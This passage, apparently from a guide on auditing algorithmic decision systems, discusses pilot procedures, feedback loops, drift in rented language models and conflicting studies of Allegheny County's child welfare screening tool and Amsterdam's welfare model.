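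The 3% figure is a good argument against treating every applicant as a suspect, but it doesn't show whether the model was worse than the caseworkers. The model screened for honest mistakes as well as fraud, and caseworkers were already sending people to investigators. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing process also discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its distrust of people on welfare. The city roughly estimated that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

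Some critics reject this use of algorithms however well it performs. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International* that the organisation wants a ban on risk profiling by governments, and wants public bodies to stop now without waiting for one. A pilot can't answer this objection, which is about whether governments should judge citizens this way at all. A city should settle that question before it spends four years on development.

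### A procedure for a pilot

The hospital can begin as Amsterdam did, by running the triage assistant on real notes without showing nurses its suggestions. If the results are acceptable, it can move to a pilot in which the suggestions affect patients. It should settle four arrangements before the pilot starts.

**Stopping rules.** The hospital plans to check the undertriage gap every month for six months. If it tested at the usual 5% level each time, it would have about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to 5% at most, but real gaps take longer to detect. In the first month, with about 90 urgent patients who need an interpreter and 510 who don't, a gap would have to exceed about 12 percentage points to count as significant. After six months, the threshold would be about five points.

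Patients could suffer harm for months under such a rule. The hospital should therefore need less evidence to pause the assistant than to conclude that it is biased, because a mistaken pause does little harm and the hospital can reverse it. It might pause the assistant if for two months in a row the estimated gap exceeds the limit it agreed with the patient panel, or if one urgent patient comes to serious harm after a nurse accepted a low suggestion. The hospital should also stop using the assistant if it hasn't shortened waits for urgent patients after six months, even if it treats all groups alike.

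Throughout the pilot, a comparison group of randomly chosen days or patients should continue without the assistant, as in a randomised trial. Nurses should record their levels as usual in this group and not see the assistant's suggestions afterwards.

**A check of unflagged cases.** An organisation that examines only flagged cases can calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share, but not how many cases the model misses. Suppose a welfare office receives 1,600 applications. The model flags 400, and investigators find problems in 180 of them. Reviewers then examine 120 of the 1,200 unflagged applications, chosen at random, and find problems in six. Each reviewed application represents ten, so the model missed about 60 applications with problems and found 180 of about 240, or 75%. With so few reviews, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 130. Comparing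 groups would take a larger sample.

Random checks affect people nobody suspects, so the office should use documents it already has and avoid home visits. Reviewers should receive the random and flagged files mixed together, without being told which is which. After Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it announced a similar pilot in a letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. The pilot would add random checks to those based on signals, to find out whether bias plays a role.

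To appeal, people need to know that the system affected their case, whom to contact and when they will get an answer. A patient in a waiting room can't wait a week, so the hospital could let patients ask for a second nurse, with an interpreter on the line. A welfare office could continue payments while it considers an appeal.

Appeals also provide evidence, if staff record them properly. Amsterdam's welfare services received 301 complaints about treatment from 2021 to 2023, but staff didn't sort them further. Since 2020, the word "discrimination" had appeared in only four complaint descriptions. That count is a poor measure of how often discrimination happens, because many people never complain and others describe it in different words. Each record should include the stage at which the problem occurred, the outcome and, if the person agrees, their group.

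Outsiders can check the results without seeing personal records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, journalists sent their tests to Amsterdam officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This protects privacy, but outsiders have to trust that the officials ran the tests correctly.

### When the system creates its own evidence

A system that passes its pilot can become biased later through a feedback loop, in which its decisions affect the data that people use to judge or retrain it.

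Suppose a city has an eastern and a western district, each with 1,000 people on welfare, and 10% of the files in each contain a mistake. In the first year, the city investigates 300 people in the east and 100 in the west. It finds 30 mistakes in the east and ten in the west. If it divides the next year's 400 investigations according to the number of mistakes found, it will again send three quarters of them to the east. The same thing will happen every year, and the records will always seem to justify it. If the city instead sends all its investigators to the district with the most recorded mistakes, it will stop learning about the west.

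The city can avoid this error by dividing the mistakes by the number of investigations, which gives 10% in both districts. That works only if the people investigated resemble those who weren't. If investigators choose the most suspicious files in the west and ordinary ones in the east, the rates will also be misleading. A small number of random checks in both districts every year solves this problem, because they don't depend on earlier suspicions.

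Feedback can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If the triage assistant correctly rates a patient as urgent, a doctor may see the patient at once and prevent a stay in intensive care. A developer who retrains the assistant to predict intensive care would then count this patient as not urgent. If the hospital prevents more of these stays among patients who speak English, the new version may rate their symptoms as less serious than the same symptoms in other patients. The developer could reduce this problem by using records from the comparison group, or by having nurses judge urgency from the information available on arrival.

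### When an audit result expires

If an organisation rents its model from a provider, bias can also change even if the data and workflow stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested this in venture capital. Models from five providers received a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, in 248,400 calls over 13 months. Within each comparison the pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied.

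OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only model from the first round, in September 2025, that Facchini could still use under the same name a year later. The prompts were identical, but the pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005 for nine effects tested together). Founders from elite universities received 0.47 standard deviations more money than other founders in 2025, and 0.37 more a year later. Founders with French names had received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names in 2025, but this advantage had disappeared. None of the nine changes was significant on its own after the strictest correction, which accounts for the study using only 36 names. The results therefore show that the pattern changed, but they don't reliably show which effects changed.

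The study also can't show why the results changed. In 2025, Facchini did not record which model had actually answered each call, so the provider may have changed the model or only how it ran. Some differences may also be ordinary variation between runs. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, but Facchini repeated each model's test only once and so couldn't tell a lasting change from noise. An auditor should run the first test on several days to learn how much the result normally varies.

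Replacing a model can move a bias to a different part of the decision. With DeepSeek's older model, founders from elite universities were seven percentage points more likely to receive funding, and those who did received about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor a year later, the gap in the amount had fallen to about €9,000, which an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported as an improvement. But the gap in the chance of funding had risen to 33 points.

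The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. Attending an elite university was an advantage in all 16 runs of the main pitch, so an old audit can still suggest where to look for bias. (Education is not a legally protected characteristic, and Facchini doesn't claim that this advantage is unfair.) Newer models are not always fairer. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and found that bias did not fall steadily or uniformly.

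Buyers may get little warning of a change. Facchini found stated notice periods of up to six months, and none for some models. In the two cases where stated and actual notice could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months instead of six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in its changelog, but nothing in the model's responses indicated the switch. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids such changes but has to maintain the model itself.

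Public descriptions of a system can also go uncorrected after tests contradict them. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, gives its status as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy than staff as advantages. The pilot had contradicted both claims two years earlier.

### What should trigger a new test

New York City's rule that an audit lasts a year is easy to enforce, but a model can change the day after the audit. Facchini recommends linking new audits to events. The hospital could use this list:

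| Event | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| The provider updates, redirects or plans to retire the model | Matched notes, before the switch if possible |
| The hospital changes the prompt, the cut-off or the display | Matched notes with the new settings, then observation of a few shifts |
| The share of patients rated urgent moves outside its usual range | Base rates and error rates by group on recent records |
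| The developer retrains the model on records it has influenced | Error rates on randomly chosen cases that reviewers judge without seeing its suggestions |
| The definition of an urgent patient changes | The undertriage gap under the old and new definitions |
| Complaints or overruled suggestions become more common in one group | A review of the individual cases within days |

Some changes are not announced, so the hospital also needs a regular check. Every month it could rerun the 400 pairs of notes from its correspondence experiment with the same prompt, and record the date and the model that answered. If each result has a margin of error of 3.6 points, the difference between two independent results has a margin of about 5.1 points (3.6 × √2). The margin should be smaller here because the notes are the same each time. A change larger than that margin would justify a full test. Until that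 test is complete, the hospital could show nurses only those suggestions that are more urgent than their own, or turn the assistant off.

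## Combining findings from several disciplines: a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania

By the end of its pilot, the hospital will have results from matched notes, interviews, patient records and perhaps a randomised trial. These results may conflict, and somebody will have to interpret them together. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has had this problem for years. Economists, computer scientists and civil liberties researchers have studied a tool that its child welfare staff use, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Economists found that racial disparities fell after the county introduced the tool, while computer scientists found that following its scores automatically would have more than doubled the disparities.

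### How the tool works

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener at the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) gathers information on the family and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so staff can choose whether to investigate only the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect.

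Since August 2016, the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records, such as earlier reports and time in jail, for everyone named in the report to estimate the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years. It converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers about 5% of the children in the data used to test the model. The tool does not use race as an input. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, and investigators never see it.

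High and low scores trigger default decisions (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. In both cases the screener sees a label instead of a number. Supervisors can override either default. In the first two years, they declined to investigate 21% of the children whose scores triggered the high-risk default.

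The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, and displayed whichever of the two scores was higher. The county later dropped this prediction because people report families for many reasons besides serious abuse. The second version dates from December 2018 (Allegheny County DHS, 2019). The county added the low-risk default at about the same time and has since widened it.

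Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as in use. It says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", although the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home.

### The gap before and after the tool

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines whether the tool changed the racial gap in the county's decisions. The study uses a difference-in-differences method to measure how the gap changed when the county introduced the tool. It covers 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 in which staff had discretion.

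Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, with a margin of error of 1.4. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then widened again, but among families with scores of 18 to 20 it fell by 6.0 points from 9.2, and this reduction lasted.

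The gap in removals within three months also narrowed. For this outcome, the researchers could use reports of abuse as a comparison group, since the county investigates all of them with or without the tool. By this estimate, the tool reduced the gap by 1.7 points, or about half. The margin of error is 1.8 points, so the true effect could be zero.

To check whether the gap had narrowed because staff were overlooking children in danger, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted the reports that staff had decided not to investigate but that involved a child whom a court removed within six months. These fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% of those involving white children. The share of all reports that led to an investigation confirming no allegation (a false positive share) also fell, from 24.8% to 20.2% for Black children and from 21.7% to 17.8% for white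 children.

The main weakness is that the county introduced the tool everywhere at once. The researchers know of no other change to screening that explains the timing. But Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary of an evaluation by Stanford researchers, repeatedly attributes the results to the tool "and surrounding policy and practice changes".

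Two of the three economists, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also have a stake in the answer because the county hired them to build the tool and they still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this, and it doesn't make their results wrong, but it makes an independent repeat of the analysis more valuable. The estimates also shrank between the draft cited in the county's 2024 review and the published article. The tool's estimated reduction in the screening gap among the highest-risk reports fell from 83% to 65%, and its estimated reduction in the removal gap fell from 73% to 48%.

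### What staff did with the scores

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had let the scores decide. They took reports from August 2016 to May 2018 and assumed that the county would automatically investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that rule, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 percentage points.

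After the study was accepted for publication, county employees told the researchers that it had used the wrong files. In those files, for example, some children had more than one identity number. The county sent new data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

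| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Scores alone (15 or more) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held, but in the new data the automatic rule would have led to investigations of many more children than staff investigated, which could explain part of its larger gap. The gap is still larger than the one staff produced under a stricter rule. If the county had investigated only the children whose scores triggered the high-risk default, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 percentage points.

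In the first analysis, the automatic rule was correct for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the second, staff were more accurate, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the rule. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate.

The team observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out why staff departed from the scores. Workers said they weighed the score against everything else in the report. One screener wanted to investigate a family with a score of 11 because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy case and untreated dental problems. Another saw no point in investigating a family with a score of 20, because the child was already in custody. Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies, and five said they took into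 account racial bias in who gets reported.

A technical fault in the tool's early months provided another test, because it showed some screeners incorrect scores. According to the county's 2024 review, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions followed the correct scores more closely than those displayed. Staff must therefore have been using other information about the families. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the fault affected few reports and that most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the episode can't show how staff would respond to a large error.

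Such scores may matter most at the extremes. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of discussions among caseworkers and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. Even then, they seldom changed a decision to match the score. In Allegheny County, where the largest change was among high scores, the default may have had more effect than the score itself.

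### Why both results can be true

Both studies examined practice with the tool, but Rittenhouse and colleagues compared it to practice before the tool, while Cheng and colleagues compared it to an automatic rule that the county has never used. The findings are consistent, because the gap can be smaller than it used to be and also smaller than the scores alone would produce.

Scores with a large racial gap could still help staff reduce the gap in their own decisions, because the gap in investigations has two sources. Staff may treat families with the same score differently, and Black families may have higher scores on average. An automatic rule eliminates unequal treatment at the same score, but the whole difference in scores carries over into investigations.

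Suppose staff receive reports about 100 Black families and 100 white families, and that 60 of the Black families and 40 of the white families have high scores. Before the tool, staff investigate 60% of high-scoring Black families and 50% of high-scoring white families. Among low-scoring families, they investigate 40% of Black families and 30% of white families. With the tool, they investigate 60% of high-scoring families and 30% of low-scoring families, regardless of race. Under an automatic rule, they would investigate every high-scoring family and no others.

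| | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| Staff with the tool | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| Scores alone | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The county's figures fit this explanation. Among reports with the same score and similar details, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points afterward. That is almost as much as the fall in the overall gap, which suggests that staff began to treat families with equal scores more alike.

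### Objections to the model and to its use

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), working with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, audited choices that developers had made in building the model. The county supplied training data from 2010 to 2014 and the model in use in July 2021, which the auditors call version 2.1. (Rittenhouse and colleagues date "version 3" to July 2019, so anyone comparing the studies should go by dates and not by version numbers.)

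The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* first criticizes the tool for giving a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. If three children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18, the screener sees a high-risk label even when the report concerns the youngest. When the auditors scored children individually, Black and other children received most scores at similar rates. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households were labeled high-risk, compared with 20% of other households, and differences in household size did not explain the gap.

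The auditors also questioned several inputs. One records whether anyone in the household has ever been on juvenile probation, which a family can never change. This was true of 27% of Black households and 9% of others. The auditors retrained the model without the probation data and measured how often a child whom a court later removed from home scored higher than a child who stayed. The figure fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. This measure averages over all scores, though, so the county should also check whether the data help identify the few families with the highest scores.

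Some of the model's inputs were records of public mental health and addiction services, which cover conditions that US law may treat as disabilities. When all other inputs were identical, a record of such treatment for the alleged perpetrator raised the score by up to three points. Three points can turn a 15, which leaves the decision to staff, into an 18, which triggers an investigation by default. A parent who pays for private therapy doesn't appear in these records. Several call screeners had made the same complaint in their interviews, and agreement between two such different methods is better evidence than either alone.

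The audit covers scores, not decisions, so it can't show how many families the county investigated because of these inputs. The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published.

Affected families raised broader objections in a separate study led by Logan Stapleton, which the county's review describes. The study's seven discussion groups had 35 participants, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants feared wider surveillance, wanted families to have more say, and thought the money would do more good if the county gave it to families. The county replies that these concerns "did not appear justified" and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of narrower racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the fear of racial bias, but not to whether the county should use a mother's medical history.

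The county has also disputed press coverage. In 2022, the Associated Press reported concerns that such tools could harden racial disparities, and drew on research by Cheng's team. An older edition of Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists two replies, one from the county and one from the researchers, who respond to inaccuracies in the account of their work.

### Sorting the disagreements

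Some of these disputes are about facts, and more analysis could settle them. In the corrected data, the racial gap fell by 0.7 points after the county introduced the tool, far less than the 3.3 points that Rittenhouse and colleagues report. The economists counted reports, while Stapleton and colleagues counted each child in a report, which gives large families more weight. The economists' data also begin five years earlier and end later, but the later end date is unlikely to explain the difference because they found the largest fall in the first year. Someone with access to the county's files could run both analyses on the same data and change one choice at a time.

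Researchers can sometimes settle a dispute about causes by looking at a group that wasn't affected. The Stanford researchers found that the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20% after the tool arrived. But it also fell by 18% for reports of abuse, which the tool didn't affect, so most of the fall probably had another cause.

Other disputes are about what to measure. The argument for using removal as a measure of harm is that a court orders it only when it considers a child to be in serious danger. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which children with higher scores had more hospital admissions for injuries, even though hospitals don't see the scores.

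However, five of the workers whom Cheng's team interviewed thought removal was a poor sign of abuse. Some teenagers, for example, enter foster care because they refuse to live with a parent. One worker noted that only the agency can remove children, so its involvement raises the risk that the tool predicts. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If this is also true in Allegheny County, the scores overstate the danger to Black children. This would also affect the economists' count of overlooked children, which relies on removals.

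High scores probably indicate danger on average, but the same score may not indicate the same danger for every group. To check, the county could compare hospital admissions for injuries among Black and white children with equal scores, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared illness among patients in the health-cost case. Hospital records have gaps too, since some families avoid doctors.

People also disagree because they compare the tool with different things. The county compares it with unaided staff and with the paper checklists that many states use. In a California study cited in the county's review, 75% of the children a similar model rated as very high risk later entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group chosen by a checklist. Participants in the discussion groups compared the tool with spending the same money on families. A model can outperform a checklist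 and still be a worse use of money than rent support, and none of the Allegheny studies tests that alternative.

The remaining question is whether a government should rank families in this way at all. An ethical review that the county commissioned found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. The evidence for greater accuracy is mixed. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) found that accuracy improved for children whom staff chose to investigate, but possibly declined slightly for the others. The county also says that before the tool, staff investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases and did not investigate 27% of the highest-risk ones. But the model itself assigned these risk levels, so using the figures as evidence of its accuracy partly assumes that it is right.

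Someone who thinks that using public services should never count against a parent would object to the tool even if it were perfectly accurate, and the ACLU's findings would not persuade someone who thinks it wrong to leave relevant records unread when a child may be in danger. Research can still inform this argument. For example, people on both sides would want to know whether parents avoid addiction treatment because they fear the county will use the record.

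### A procedure for combining the evidence

An examiner should start by listing the questions that the decision depends on, and only then look for studies. Starting with the studies hides any question that nobody has investigated. This is a version for Allegheny County:

| Question | Method | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the racial gap narrow after the tool arrived? | Change in the gap over time | Yes, by 3.3 points | Other changes at the time; 0.7 points in another analysis |
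| Would the scores alone produce a larger gap? | Simulation on past reports | Yes, 17.9 points against 7.1 | The county doesn't use them this way |
| Why do staff depart from the scores? | Observation and interviews | To weigh the allegation and allow for one-sided records | Interviews at least three years after the decisions |
| Do staff resist wrong scores? | Comparison during a fault | Apparently, for small errors | Few reports affected |
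| Do the inputs burden some families unfairly? | Audit of the model | Probation and treatment records raise scores and add little accuracy | Scores only, not decisions |
| What do affected people object to? | Discussion groups | Surveillance, bias, lack of influence | Can't show how common each view is |
| Are children safer? | No trial in Allegheny County | Fewer injury admissions in the trial by Grimon and Mills | Colorado, with few Black families and no default |

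The team next searches for conflicts between the findings, a step that teams tend to avoid when they want to finish a report. One member can check whether each pair of findings could both be true. They should also look for later versions of each study, since the Allegheny estimates changed between drafts and the Colorado researchers withdrew a result. The team then writes down a reason for each conflict and what would resolve it.

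| Apparent conflict | Type | Likely reason | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap fell, but the scores alone would widen it | Comparison case | Different alternatives to current practice | Nothing further; both results stand |
| The gap fell by 3.3 points or by 0.7 | Fact | Different years, or reports against children | Both analyses on the same files |
| Workers say that families on benefits score higher; the county says benefits lowered the score for 45% of families | Measure | The benefits themselves, or other records that such families tend to have | Changing one input at a time |
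| High scores mean danger, or only removal | Measure | Removal is a proxy | Injury admissions at equal scores, by race |
| The county should improve the tool or abandon it | Value | Different views of what the state may do with records | A public decision by elected officials |

A team shouldn't resolve conflicting results by averaging them. If one analysis gives 3.3 points and another gives 0.7, reporting "about two points" matches neither result and hides the fact that somebody may have made a mistake.

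The report should also record each objection that the team doesn't accept, in the objector's own words, with the evidence on each side and the reason for rejecting it. The objectors should check the wording. In Allegheny County, the concern about surveillance would stay in the record as unanswered, because studies of racial gaps don't address it.

Finally, one named person makes and signs the decision. For the triage assistant, this might be the hospital's medical director, who would state which findings they relied on, which objections they overruled, and what result would lead them to reopen the decision. A committee can advise, but if "the team" decides, a patient with a complaint has no specific person to write to. The decision-maker should not have built the system or have a budget that depends on it.

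### How mixed teams fail

A statistician and an interviewer can work on the same team without learning from each other. Often the statistician finds a pattern, and the interviewer then collects quotations to illustrate it. The study by Cheng and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. The team showed workers figures on the racial gap, including the difference between the workers' decisions and the tool's recommendations, then asked what they thought and how they worked with the tool to ensure fairness. Their answers are informative, but they were explaining a result that flattered them, based on decisions at least three years old. The researchers acknowledge the delay and present their explanations as hypotheses.

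Interviews are more useful when they produce predictions that data could disprove. If staff correct for long histories with public agencies, then among families with the same score, they should more often decline to investigate those with long histories. The county's data could show whether they do. The hospital's interviewers should also write down what they expect before they see any results, for example that undertriage is worst on nights when the telephone line keeps dropping. An analyst can then check that prediction against the call log.

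Teams also make the opposite mistake of dismissing people's accounts because a statistic seems to contradict them. In interviews reported in the county's review, some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. The review still concludes that the county has used the tool prudently, partly because staff often override it. The pressure and the frequent overrides can both be real, since a worker who often overrides the tool may still give in on a busy day. A useful next step is to find out which families' reports arrive on busy days.

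Misunderstandings are harder to notice when disciplines use the same word for different things. To Allegheny's call screeners, "safety" means whether a child is in danger now and "risk" means what may happen later, while the model's "risk" is the chance of removal from home within two years. The economists' "false positive rate" is a false positive share. A team can prevent most of this confusion with a one-page glossary that gives a formula or an example for each term.

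Teams may also count the same evidence twice. Allegheny County's summary reports "striking alignment" between three studies of racial gaps, but two of them use the county's own records, so a mistake in those records could affect both. The Stanford evaluation reported smaller gaps in investigations and removals but did not mark these reductions as statistically significant. Agreement between studies is more convincing when their data, methods and funding are separate.

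Whose findings count often depends on money and time. If the hospital pays an analyst for a year and an interviewer for two weeks, the report will be mostly about error rates. The hospital can budget for a second round of interviews after the first results, so the interviewer can ask about whatever the analyst failed to explain. It can also let each team member approve every sentence about their own findings. An interviewer who spent ten nights in the emergency department will notice if someone writes in the summary that nurses "review" each suggestion when most of them only glance at it.
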